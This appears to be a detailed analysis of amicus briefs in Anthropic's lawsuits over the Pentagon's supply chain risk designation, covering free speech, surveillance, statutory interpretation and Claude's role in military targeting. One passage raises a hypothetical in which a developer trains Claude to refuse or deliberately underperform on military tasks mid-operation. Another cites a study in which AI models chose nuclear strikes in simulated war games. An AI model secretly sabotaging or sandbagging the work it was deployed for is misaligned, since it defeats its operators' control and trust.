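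FIRE's group also accused the government of coercion, meaning the use of threats to suppress future speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court let the gun rights group sue a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. Hegseth's ultimatum was a threat, but it demanded a change to a contract, so the coercion argument also depends on whether Anthropic's restrictions count as expression.

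### Whether Claude's output is Anthropic's speech

Anthropic's staff select the data Claude learns from and write the principles that shape its answers and refusals. The groups began their compelled speech claim by arguing that these choices are expressive, like an editor's. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social media companies can express themselves by deciding which posts to show.

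They cited *Barnette* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not make schoolchildren salute the flag. They argued that if Claude's answers express Anthropic's views, the government cannot demand a Claude without safeguards, just as it cannot tell a newspaper what to print. EFF agreed with Anthropic's position, which it summarized as a rule against coercing a private company "to rewrite its code to serve government ends".

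The groups added that national security does not lower the standard the government must meet. They cited *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court required a stronger justification than the government wanted. But the government still won that case, and the court let it forbid Americans to train groups on its terrorist list, even in how to settle disputes peacefully.

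Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to leave the compelled speech claim out of the complaint, because courts have not settled whether an AI model's output is speech. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Moody*, asked in a separate opinion whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions to an AI model. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit a mother brought after her son's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said in May 2025 that she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

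Even if Claude's output is speech, it may not be Anthropic's speech. Claude writes in response to a user, and Anthropic does not know beforehand what Claude will write. An analyst who asks Claude to summarize intelligence reports is unlikely to read the summary as Anthropic's beliefs.

In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools objected to a law that withheld federal money from universities that excluded military recruiters. The Supreme Court ruled against them unanimously, partly because students could tell that the schools did not necessarily agree with the recruiters. The Pentagon could similarly argue that its staff can tell that Anthropic does not necessarily agree with what Claude produces for them.

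Some of Claude's output also carries out actions rather than expressing ideas. In the groups' example, the Pentagon has Claude study intelligence, choose targets, select weapons and launch missiles. Few people would call a launch command an opinion, even though Claude might do all this by producing text. Anthropic had strong reasons to object to such a use, but those reasons concerned safety and human life more than freedom of expression.

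The groups said the Pentagon was demanding that Anthropic change Claude, but the negotiations were about contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce the two restrictions technically, so dropping them might not have changed any of Claude's answers.

A ruling for the groups on this point could also have affected ordinary AI regulation. If everything a model produces is its developer's speech, a company could challenge a law requiring chatbots to direct suicidal users to a crisis line under the First Amendment. The company might lose, but the state would have to justify the law in court.

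The claim is more convincing in a narrower form. In March the groups imagined a Pentagon employee asking Claude whether it is patriotic to oppose the war in Iran. If the government ordered Anthropic to train Claude to answer no, it would be dictating a political opinion, and the comparison with the flag salute would be much closer. But the Pentagon had asked to use Claude for anything lawful and had not prescribed any answers. The retaliation claim was easier to accept because a judge could protect Amodei's public statements without deciding whether Claude speaks for Anthropic.

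### What the government can buy

The ACLU and CDT wanted the Washington judges to understand why Anthropic's warning about surveillance mattered. Their brief, attached to the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), does not address autonomous weapons or whether Claude's output is speech.

Much of their evidence concerned data that the Pentagon buys. Phone apps and websites collect information about their users, and companies called data brokers combine and sell it. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in a 2021 memorandum that it had bought location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. It kept the American records in a separate database, which its staff could search with internal approval.

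The military has also bought

- access to Locate X, a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it, and find out where else one of them has been,
- location data from X-Mode, which collected it through other companies' apps, including a weather app and a popular Muslim prayer app, and
- internet traffic records that can reveal which websites a person visits.

The OpenAI and Google employees had described how AI could combine such records. The ACLU and CDT added that purchased location data may not include names, but that AI can quickly link phones to people on a large scale. They also warned about mistakes, noting that police reliance on face recognition had led to at least 12 known wrongful arrests in the United States.

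They had less evidence about what the Pentagon was doing with AI. They acknowledged that the public knows "relatively little" about this, and one of their main sources on the intelligence agencies' plans was a 2021 commission report. They showed that the Pentagon had bought the data and that AI could analyze it, but not that anyone had used Claude to do so.

### What the law allowed

A government agency can obtain similar information in several ways, and the legal requirements differ. The position when ACLU and CDT filed in March was roughly as follows:

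| How the government gets the information | Legal requirement |
|---|---|
| Demands a week of a customer's location records from a phone company | A warrant |
| Demands a customer's account records from a bank | No warrant under the Constitution |
| Buys location data from a broker | No court order, according to the Pentagon |
| Intercepts a foreigner's messages to an American under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | No individual warrant |

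The main privacy statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, limits when the government can demand data from companies that carry or store communications, but it doesn't cover data brokers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act regulates several kinds of surveillance without expressly mentioning data purchases. The Pentagon's manual lets its intelligence staff collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe a mission requires it. The manual counts anything the public can buy as publicly available.

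The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches. In two cases from the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that it does not protect bank records or the telephone numbers a person dials, because the customer has shared them with a company. In *Carpenter* (2018), the court declined to extend this reasoning to a week of phone location records and required a warrant, because such records reveal so much about a person's life.

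The Pentagon holds that *Carpenter* doesn't apply to data anyone can buy. The ACLU and CDT thought this reading too narrow, but it has some support, since Chief Justice John Roberts described the decision as "narrow" and said it did not address collection for national security.

An advisory report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence made a weaker argument, suggesting that a data broker might consent to the search on behalf of the people in its files, at least if they were not present to object. But people seldom know that a broker is selling their data, so they seldom have a chance to object.

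The ACLU and CDT also doubted that the word "lawful" would restrain the Pentagon. After a law authorized the government to collect business records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations, officials secretly interpreted the law to cover records of almost every phone call made in the United States. When people sue over secret surveillance, the government usually argues that they cannot prove it watched them, or that the case would expose state secrets. Under the "all lawful uses" term, the Pentagon would therefore have interpreted its own limits and rarely had to defend its interpretation in court.

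### A supplier's refusal

Anthropic's restriction would have covered some surveillance that the law did not restrict. For example, an agency could buy a year of location data for a large city and ask an AI model to list everyone who attended political protests. In the Pentagon's view, buying the data requires no warrant, so the "all lawful uses" term might well permit the request. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans would almost certainly forbid using Claude for it.

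The ACLU supports the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would prevent agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House of Representatives passed a version in April 2024, but the Senate did not. An official could argue that Congress knows about these purchases and has chosen not to stop them, though Congress may only have failed to agree. In either case, the law did not require a company to help.

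The ACLU and CDT argued that the government may not punish a company for speaking about a danger of this kind. They did not ask the judges to impose Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon. Their brief best supports the protected speech part of the retaliation test, because it shows that Anthropic was talking about an important public question. It does less to show why the Pentagon acted, since Anthropic could have been right about every gap in privacy law and still have lost its contract for an unrelated reason.

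In a footnote, the ACLU and CDT also questioned the scope of Anthropic's surveillance restriction. They cited a newspaper report that the company had not objected to Claude being used on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Under section 702 of that law, the government had nearly 300,000 foreign targets and collected hundreds of millions of communications a year, including many messages from Americans. Both groups regard this as sweeping surveillance of Americans. If the report was accurate, Anthropic's restriction would not have covered one of the programs they most object to.

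### The government employees' union

AFGE argued in San Francisco that the case was the "latest chapter" in a Trump administration campaign against its perceived enemies. According to Lima-Strong and Hendrix, the union's brief said the government had repeatedly cited national security to justify retaliation against unions, law firms, universities and individuals, and had now done so against an AI company. The union described the justification in other cases as "hollow" and warned that people throughout the AI industry would become afraid to speak freely.

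AFGE had its own dispute with Trump, who issued an executive order in 2025 ending collective bargaining at many federal agencies, largely on national security grounds. AFGE and other unions sued, calling the order retaliation for their opposition to his policies. Twenty-two state attorneys general supported the unions, including Minnesota's Keith Ellison, who called the order a "clear and transparent attempt to retaliate", according to his office's *Attorney General leads multi-state brief in support of federal employees’ right* (2025).

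The California Attorney General's Office reported in *Attorney General Bonta Files Amicus Brief Supporting Challenge to Trump Administration’s Attempt* (2025) that the unions won a preliminary injunction and the government appealed. In August 2025 appeals judges suspended the injunction, concluding that Trump would probably have issued the order even if the unions had not criticized him. The ruling weakened the union's comparison, because the government could make the same argument about Anthropic's refusal.

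The rulings on law firms are a better precedent. In 2025 Trump issued orders penalizing several firms for their clients, cases or lawyers, and federal judges in Washington struck down four of the orders. FIRE's group cited three of these rulings but not the fourth, which was won by Perkins Coie, the firm that wrote the group's brief. Perkins Coie had experience with this kind of dispute, but it also had an interest in seeing courts limit such orders.

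The government's penalties against law firms and universities help show that its threats deter companies, because a company that has watched them is more likely to believe a threat. But the president's reasons for attacking a law firm are weak evidence of why Hegseth designated Anthropic. The comparison is strongest for the presidential directive, which Trump issued himself.

### How the briefs changed

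The ACLU and CDT probably changed their brief little between March and April. The docket in Anthropic's Washington case lists the two versions at 6,486 and 6,496 words. Clearinghouse lists three ACLU lawyers who signed the March brief as lawyers in the San Francisco case. None of them appears in the docket entries up to 16 March, so the ACLU may have joined the June round there.

FIRE and its partners expanded their Washington brief from 5,151 words in March to 5,566 in April. Their two San Francisco briefs differ more in substance:

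| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| What the First Amendment protects | Mainly Anthropic's choices about Claude | Those choices and Anthropic's public statements about them |
| How much of Claude's activity is speech | "Everything" it does | No such general statement |
| Examples of compelled speech | Missile strikes and the Iran question | Missile strikes only |
| Evidence of motive | Mostly social media posts | The same posts and Michael's memorandum |
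| Surveillance | A separate First Amendment argument | Background to Anthropic's concerns |

The groups' most important change was to their retaliation claim. In March, they had argued that the government punished Anthropic for its choices about Claude's responses. A judge who doubted that those choices were speech would have had reason to doubt the claim too. In June, they added Anthropic's public discussion of the Pentagon's demands, so a judge could accept the claim without deciding whether those choices were speech.

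They kept the compelled speech claim but dropped some of its weaker parts, including the statement that everything Claude does is "speech-driven". Lin's March ruling may have influenced them, since it focused on the government's reaction to Anthropic's "public stance".

They also updated their evidence of a wider pattern. In March they had cited a new lawsuit over government pressure on the makers of an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers. In June they added that a judge had granted an injunction in that case.

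The groups dropped a surveillance example from March in which an agency used AI to infer that someone attended a particular mosque. They instead cited a judge on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees some of the government's secret programs. The judge had acknowledged that it was hard to get full accounts of those programs and to check whether the government was following the rules.

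## Former officials, judges and policy writers

Anthropic's supporters included people who had run parts of the armed forces and people who wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly. Retired officers, former government lawyers, 149 former judges and a group of technology policy writers filed briefs for the company. Much of their argument was that Congress wrote the supply chain laws to protect the government from sabotage, and that a company does not commit sabotage by refusing a contract term in open negotiations.

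A court could accept that argument without deciding why Hegseth acted or whether Claude's output is speech, the questions that complicated the First Amendment claims. But the argument fits section 3252 much better than section 4713, because Congress worded the two laws differently.

### Former commanders and security officials

Nearly two dozen retired senior officers and former service secretaries filed together, including several civilians who had run the Navy and the Air Force. According to Lima-Strong and Hendrix, the group argued that a law-abiding military is "weakened, not strengthened, by government actions that lack legal foundation". It also accused "civilian political leadership" of misusing security powers to take revenge on a company.

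The retired officers complained that the Pentagon's civilian leaders had gone beyond what Congress allowed. Congress is part of civilian control too, so it isn't enough to reply that generals don't choose the military's suppliers.

Like Microsoft and the trade associations, the officers feared that technology companies would stop seeking Pentagon business and that troops would then go without the best equipment. They assumed that the armed forces should have advanced technology.

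The early evidence does not support this. By 1 May eight companies had agreements to supply AI for classified networks, so the designation had not deterred the largest developers. It may even have persuaded some of them to accept the Pentagon's terms. But the officers were worried about the long term, and there is no record of startups that decide not to bid for military contracts.

Several of the former senior national security officials had served Republican presidents. Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026), from an association of mostly conservative lawyers, names Peter Keisler, acting attorney general under George W. Bush, and Donald Ayer, deputy attorney general under George H.W. Bush. They told Lin that the case was about "pretext and punishment". They also quoted *Alice in Wonderland*, "sentence first, verdict afterwards", because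 Hegseth had announced the designation before anyone completed the legally required steps.

The officials added that the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or group without a trial. In their April brief, summarized in Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War, D.C. Circuit* (2026), they said the ban also covers threats of such punishment. This is one of their weaker arguments, because the ban restrains legislatures and most courts have refused to apply it to the executive branch. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a similar claim from Kaspersky, a Russian software company whose products Congress had barred from federal computers. The judges saw the law as a way to protect the computers rather than to punish the company.

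The officials' March brief called the case "the latest chapter in the concerted campaign" of retaliation by the Trump administration. The government employees' union used almost the same words in a brief it filed the same day. Both "latest chapter" and "concerted campaign" are stock phrases, so the similarity is only weak evidence that the lawyers saw each other's drafts.

Leon Panetta, who was CIA director and then defense secretary under President Obama, filed a 34-page brief jointly with the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, on 22 April. The docket in Anthropic's Washington case has no summary of their arguments. Clearinghouse also lists their lawyer, Matthew Klapper, in the San Francisco case, so they probably took part in the June round there. Panetta led the CIA while it carried out drone strikes in Pakistan, so he probably didn't support Anthropic out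 of a general dislike of military technology.

Other former officials defended the two restrictions themselves in an open letter. Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon's Tactics* named the former CIA director Michael Hayden and the retired vice admiral Donald Arthur among those who signed. The signatories wrote that the restrictions "are not fringe positions", and that a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons is "consistent with the laws of armed conflict". The second claim is modest, since a country can ban a weapon that the laws of war permit. Hayden was a surprising ally on surveillance because he had led the National Security Agency when it began intercepting some Americans' communications without warrants after the September 11 attacks.

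### What counts as a supply chain risk

The two laws define a supply chain risk similarly, with a few important differences. The Pentagon repeats the section 3252 definition in a standard contract clause, *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022). The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, quoted the section 4713 definition in its April brief. The statute defines the technology it covers broadly, according to an unofficial copy hosted by CustomsMobile.

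| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
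| What the law protects | Certain national security systems | A wider range of technology, down to products with "embedded or incidental information technology" |

Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor who used to work on national security law at the Justice Department, based his brief on the purpose of these laws. He argued that Congress was mainly worried about secret threats, not suppliers negotiating in "good faith", and that the threat Congress had in mind "bears no resemblance to the circumstances of this case".

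He had published a longer version of the argument a week before Anthropic sued. In *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) started by working out the meaning of "adversary", which Congress left undefined in section 3252, from the verbs around it. People who sabotage a system, or maliciously add a function its owner doesn't want, are hostile and usually try to avoid detection. A typical case would be a chip maker that hides a back door in a military radio. Anthropic, by contrast, had written its restrictions into a contract, and the Pentagon knew about them when it signed.

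The Pentagon could argue that the restrictions meet the definition because they "deny" it some uses of Claude. Endrias and Rozenshtein replied that the definition requires an adversary to first tamper with the system in some way, and that denial is one of the possible results. If denial alone were enough, a license that limited a program to 500 users would make its seller a supply chain risk, and the law would cover "any vendor limitation the Pentagon dislikes".

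This is a convincing reading of section 3252, and it is the best part of their case. Their supporting arguments vary in quality:

- **History.** Besides the worry about globalization behind section 3252, Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed to the 2018 law, which followed concern about Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. This shows what Congress had in mind, but laws often cover more than the problem that prompted them.
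- **Procedure.** Section 3252 gives the company no notice and no chance to respond. Endrias and Rozenshtein thought Congress would only have accepted this for foreign enemies, who have weaker constitutional rights. But Congress may have accepted it because section 3252 protects a smaller set of very sensitive systems.
- **Scale.** In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency powers law did not authorize Trump's tariffs. Three of the justices relied on the "major questions" doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic importance. Excluding one supplier from military work is a much smaller decision than taxing imports, so the doctrine may not apply.

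University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed for Understanding AI* (2026) reported that he predicted the government would have a hard time in court. He assumed the Pentagon would use section 3252, a 2011 law. Two days after his article with Endrias appeared, Anthropic received letters citing section 3252 and a second law.

### The case for a broader reading

Section 4713 supports the Pentagon's case better than section 3252 does. Congress passed it seven years later and wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". Judges usually assume that Congress intends such a change in wording to change the meaning. An American company is legally a person, so on its face the definition covers a domestic supplier that no hostile government backs.

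"Manipulate" is also a more neutral word than "subvert", and "maliciously" applies only to adding unwanted functions. Anthropic trains Claude and supplies new versions of it, and believes that some military uses are wrong. An official could argue that it might train a later version to refuse those uses, or to perform them badly, in the middle of an operation, and that this would be manipulating the software in a way that disrupts its use. The law applies if someone "may" do this, so the Pentagon does not have to prove that Anthropic has done it or plans to.

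On this view, the contract dispute is evidence of a motive rather than the risk itself. Rozenshtein's point that Anthropic negotiated openly therefore doesn't refute the argument, because a company that objects publicly can still act on its objection in secret.

The broader reading is dangerous because it has no obvious limit. Most software companies can change their products after selling them, and many would object to some conceivable military use. If the ability to interfere and a disagreement are enough, the Pentagon could designate almost any software supplier that argues with it. A careful official would also look for further evidence, such as signs that the company had interfered before. Anthropic said that its two restrictions had "not affected a single government mission".

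The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation offered the Washington judges a narrower reading of section 4713. Under a long-standing rule of interpretation, a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things like the specific items before it. In a law about "cars, trucks and other vehicles", for instance, "other vehicles" probably doesn't include airplanes. The foundation argued that, under this rule, "otherwise manipulate" in section 4713 covers only hostile acts like sabotage. Under a broader reading, it said, a company that collected performance data to look for bugs could become a supply chain risk.

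The list does not fit the rule perfectly, because it includes "extract data", which a company can do innocently. The foundation also went too far when it said Congress meant deliberate acts by an adversary "during a time of war". Neither definition mentions war, and a law against tampering would be of little use if it applied only in wartime.

The government has a harder task under section 3252, where it must argue that the word "adversary" covers Anthropic. It could point out that Congress wrote "foreign adversary" in other laws, such as the 2024 law on TikTok, but left out "foreign" here. Some dictionary definitions also support the government. In its June brief, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) said that dictionaries define an adversary as a "hostile opponent". But the definitions it quoted included "an opponent; esp., opposing counsel" and someone who "contends with,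 opposes, or resists", and Anthropic did resist the Pentagon. The words around "adversary" help the company much more, because they concern sabotage of a computer system, which is not expected of ordinary opponents such as opposing counsel.

Lin accepted the narrow reading of section 3252, and the Washington judges upheld the designation under section 4713.

### Whether the Pentagon needed to go so far

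Even if Anthropic fits a definition, both laws require the defense secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Technology policy groups and writers focused mainly on this requirement. They included the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank; the Institute for Progress, which works on innovation policy; the policy writer Dean Ball; and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel.

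Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) is the most sympathetic to the Pentagon of all the briefs supporting Anthropic. It says that the Pentagon's power over supply chain risks "deserves serious respect" and asks the Washington judges to protect that power. But it objects that nothing in the record showed that officials had followed the steps in section 4713 before excluding Anthropic. It argues that Congress wanted "disciplined risk management", with exclusion reserved for cases where milder measures would fail.

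Endrias and Rozenshtein listed some of those measures. The Pentagon could have ended the contract, as the OpenAI and Google employees also suggested, or accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to make autonomous weapons more reliable.

Neither step would have removed Claude from other contractors' products, but the Pentagon had other ways to deal with a fear of tampering. For example, it could have tested each new version of Claude before installing it, or kept a version it had already tested and refused updates. If the secretary never considered such steps, it would be hard to show that they were unavailable.

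Like the trade associations, Endrias and Rozenshtein saw the six-month phase-out as a sign that the exclusion was unnecessary. They also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that American forces used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran hours after Trump announced the ban. That could be consistent with the ban, because an army might keep a suspect tool for a while if losing it in the middle of a campaign would be worse. The continued use is harder to reconcile with the shortened procedure the Pentagon followed under section 4713, which is for urgent cases.

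A victory on procedure might not have helped Anthropic for long, because the Pentagon could have redone the paperwork and reached the same result. Endrias and Rozenshtein conceded that the procedural faults were "probably curable". The Pentagon did reconsider the designation. On 4 June Anthropic told the Washington judges that it had received the government's decision, and later that month the judges combined the company's second petition with its first.

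### How far judges should defer

The 149 former judges addressed the government's most general defense, that courts should leave national security to the executive branch. The group included both Republican and Democratic appointees, according to a CNN report carried by the local television station KQ2. Their law firm, Gibson Dunn (2026), said they denied that there is any "national security" exception to the ordinary principles of judicial review. Gregg Costa, the lawyer who led the work, is also a former federal appeals judge.

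Above the Law's *Former Judges Practically Begging D.C. Circuit To Do The Right Thing* (2026) quoted the former judges as saying that courts have a duty to keep the executive within the powers Congress gives it, and that this duty "does not go away" when officials say they are acting under a security law. MLex's *US judges back Anthropic in challenge to risk designation* (2026) quoted their claim that a security concern "does not displace the ordinary rules of statutory construction".

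Their arguments about the meaning of the statutes are strong. A judge needs no military expertise to decide whether "adversary" can include an American supplier, or to check whether the Pentagon sent Congress the required notice. But judging whether Anthropic might tamper with Claude during a war requires a prediction about danger, and courts have traditionally deferred to the executive on such predictions. The two kinds of question are hard to separate under section 4713, because the more broadly a court reads "manipulate", the more the case depends on the Pentagon's prediction.

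The leading precedent on deference is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Supreme Court refused to let a review board second-guess the denial of a security clearance. The Court said judges are reluctant to interfere in military and security matters unless Congress has provided otherwise. Congress did so in the 2018 law by sending challenges to the Washington appeals court, and the policy groups relied on this provision. They suggested that if the judges needed more information, they could order the Pentagon to hand over its documents in secret.

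Section 3252 leaves less room for judicial review because it bars courts from hearing a challenge when the Pentagon has limited disclosure of its decision for security reasons. Endrias and Rozenshtein thought Anthropic could get past this bar. They argued that it applies only to actions the statute authorizes, and that it does not mention constitutional claims, which courts will usually hear unless Congress clearly rules them out. Hegseth had also published his reasons on social media, so they thought he could hardly claim that security required him to hide them.

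They also cited two cases from 2021, in which judges blocked the Pentagon's designation of Luokung, a mapping company, and Xiaomi, a phone maker, as Chinese military companies. In Luokung's case, the judge found that the Pentagon had probably acted arbitrarily. If a court could protect a Chinese company from an unsupported security label, it could presumably protect an American one. However, neither company supplied software that the US military was using in a war.

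The former national security officials gave a different reason not to defer to the government. They said that judges owe no deference to a security judgment that is only a pretext, and cited *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In that case, the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because officials had made up their reason for adding it.

A year earlier, though, the same court had upheld Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, despite his hostile statements about Muslims, because the policy had a plausible security purpose. The government could compare Anthropic's case to that one. Hegseth's insults suggest he wanted to punish the company, but he may also have believed it was dangerous for a supplier to have a veto over military operations. The officials' argument works only if judges conclude that the security reason was false,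 or at least that it did not drive the decision.

The former judges wrote that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic" and that the company only wanted not to be "punished on its way out the door".

### Why some conservatives objected

Dean Ball was an AI adviser in Trump's White House in 2025 and helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for faster adoption of AI across the government, including the military. Opposition to Trump or to military AI therefore does not easily explain why he signed the brief. Its arguments concern lawful procedure and keeping the Pentagon's powers useful.

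The second reason is that misuse could weaken the government's supply chain powers, which matter in competition with China. The policy groups wrote that strong powers stay "lawful and lasting" only if officials make the findings Congress required. People who worry about Chinese technology in American networks have good reason to want those powers to last. If the Pentagon uses them in a contract dispute, a court may interpret them narrowly or Congress may cut them back, leaving officials with a weaker tool against a supplier that really is hostile. Several of the brief's backers specialize in China, including the economist Martin Chorzempa and the newsletter ChinaTalk. Michael Sobolik, a prominent advocate of a tougher policy toward Beijing, joined them in April.

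The group was not uniformly conservative. Saif Khan, for instance, had worked on technology policy in the Biden administration.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation made a more traditional free-market case. It contrasted the American system, in which private companies develop technology and the military adapts it, with China's "massive state-led investments". It cited figures that put American investment in AI at $109.1 billion in 2024, nearly 12 times China's. It argued that a government that blacklists a leading company over its opinions gives up some of that advantage, and that taxpayers lose when agencies can't choose the best product. It added that the administration's own executive order of December 2025 had called AI development important to national security.

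The foundation went too far in predicting that the government's actions would "cripple" Anthropic, but it had better evidence of harm to the company's business outside the military. It noted that the Treasury, State, Energy and Health departments had announced they would stop using Claude, and that a grocery chain and a drug company had become reluctant to work with Anthropic.

Those losses were central to the foundation's constitutional argument, which concerned the conditions that government attaches to its money. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal funds to fight AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but it could not use the money to control what the groups said elsewhere. The foundation accepted that the Pentagon could end its contract with Anthropic because of the company's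 limits on surveillance, but objected when agencies with no interest in surveillance or weapons dropped the company too. This argument fits the presidential directive better than the section 4713 designation, which applies only to Pentagon work.

The foundation made one factual mistake, writing that Anthropic had placed "technical limitations" on its tools that prevented some kinds of surveillance. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions. The mistake could have hurt Anthropic because a supplier that can block a military user remotely is closer to the threat the Pentagon described than one that can only complain about a broken contract.

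The foundation was also worried about the separation of powers. Congress may give an agency authority only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's decisions. The foundation argued that the law contains no such principle if any supplier negotiating with the government can be an adversary. The Supreme Court has not struck down a law on this ground since 1935, and it upheld the law at issue in the 2025 decision that the foundation quoted. The argument is stronger as a reason to read the statutes narrowly than as a reason to strike them down.

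Endrias and Rozenshtein also warned that the Hegseth directive's ban on "any commercial activity", taken literally, could have shut Anthropic down, because Amazon and Google are military contractors and supply the computing power Anthropic runs on. When the government wanted to stop its contractors from using Huawei equipment, it went to Congress for a law. Endrias and Rozenshtein compared the treatment of Anthropic to the start of a "partial nationalization" of the AI industry, in which the state takes a company's technology if it can and otherwise destroys the company.

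## Human rights groups and commentators who doubted both sides

Four human rights and technology groups told Lin in March that both Anthropic and the Pentagon were in the wrong. They said the Pentagon was already using Claude unlawfully in the war with Iran, with people approving the strikes, and that Anthropic's two restrictions did nothing to prevent it. They were the only ones on record in either lawsuit to file "in support of neither party".

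Other critics doubted Anthropic's motives. Daniel Dobrygowski, the lawyer who described the company's supporters as a coalition, asked why technology executives should settle moral questions at all.

### The claim that existing use was unlawful

Lima-Strong and Hendrix reported that four groups wanted Lin to consider the dispute within "the broader unlawfulness of the parties' collaboration". They were the Abolitionist Law Center, which campaigns against state and corporate violence; Access Now, which defends digital rights internationally; the Center for Constitutional Rights, which has brought international law into American courts for decades; and Tech Justice Law, which had helped bring lawsuits over Character AI's chatbot.

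The groups based their argument on three rules of the laws of war. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilian ones, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and may use force only where a legitimate military purpose requires it. A person has to apply these rules to each target. The groups argued that AI now recommends targets too quickly for anyone to do so, and that many strikes are therefore unlawful even though a person makes the final decision.

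The Catholic scholars had also insisted on human judgment in each killing, but they objected to weapons that kill without human involvement. The practice the four groups opposed keeps a person involved, and Anthropic's terms allowed it.

Human rights groups set out the legal case most fully in June, in Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026). They relied on the War Crimes Act of 1996, which makes grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions a federal crime. They wrote that obeying Anthropic's two restrictions would not make a strike legal, and that a permissive usage policy could be evidence that the company was complicit. They added that soldiers, officials and company officers might face prosecution abroad, because any country may prosecute certain war crimes wherever they happen.

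### Claude's part in choosing targets

The military used Claude through the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by the software company Palantir. The platform combines satellite images, intercepted communications and other intelligence. It grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon program that Google left in 2018.

Accounts of what Claude does in Maven differ slightly. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026), Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them by importance and help match weapons to them. Manson and Chang (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*, wrote that the tools help generate "points of interest". This second description leaves more of the work to people, who must still decide whether a point of interest is a target. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb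 Iran. But How Exactly?*, cited a newspaper report that the military had also used Claude to assess intelligence and simulate battles.

In early March, the Pentagon had still not explained how it was using Claude, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). The tip sheet said the military had also used the model in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

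Soldiers call the steps from finding a target to destroying it the "kill chain". The groups said that AI had shortened it from days or weeks to seconds. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said it hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. But that rate doesn't measure how long people spent on each target. Fifty teams working at once could have spent 72 minutes on each, and planners may have chosen many of the targets before the war began.

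The groups' best evidence of reviews lasting seconds comes from Israel's campaign in Gaza, where soldiers reportedly sometimes checked only that a target was male. For the United States, they cited an expert who said that officers now have "a much narrower time band" for evaluating a recommendation. They also quoted a declaration filed by Anthropic that Claude could deliver "actionable intelligence within seconds", but this describes the model's speed, and an officer could still take much longer to review the result.

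### Whether speed prevents a proper check

The groups argued that proper checks would use up most of the time AI saves, so the military can gain speed only by skipping them. This argument fails when checking takes much less time than the work AI replaces. If analysts need ten hours to find a target and one hour to check that attacking it is lawful, an AI that cuts the search to a minute saves almost ten hours, even with the full check. The argument is stronger where checking means repeating the search, for example because an officer can't tell which of thousands of images led to the recommendation.

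The groups had better evidence about how people behave. In one study they cited, 39 of 40 participants followed faulty automated recommendations that they could have checked for themselves. The Pentagon also seems unlikely to spend the time it saves on extra checks. Its AI strategy includes the phrase "speed wins", and the groups quoted Hegseth calling rules of engagement "stupid".

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who directed Project Maven, supports military AI but shared some of this concern. According to Manson and Chang, he told a Stanford University workshop that "Type A" officers might use the extra time to make more decisions rather than better ones.

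The groups also cited a less relevant study, in which leading AI models, including one version of Claude, chose nuclear strikes in 95% of simulated war games. The study is a reason not to let a model decide strategy, but a court could learn little from it about how well a model reads satellite images or how carefully an officer reviews its suggestions.

Even if officers did rush, "war crime" is a hard charge to prove. The crimes the groups listed include "wilful killing", and killing civilians through carelessness does not obviously qualify. An officer who barely looks at a recommendation may have neglected a duty to check, but if the target turns out to be a missile battery, few people would call the strike a war crime. The groups' broader claim, that hurried approval breaks the laws of war, is easier to defend.

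They also pointed to President Trump's threat in April that "a whole civilization will die tonight", which they thought raised the possibility that the military was targeting civilians on purpose, or would be willing to. Such a threat is equally relevant to intent whether or not the military uses AI.

### From March to June

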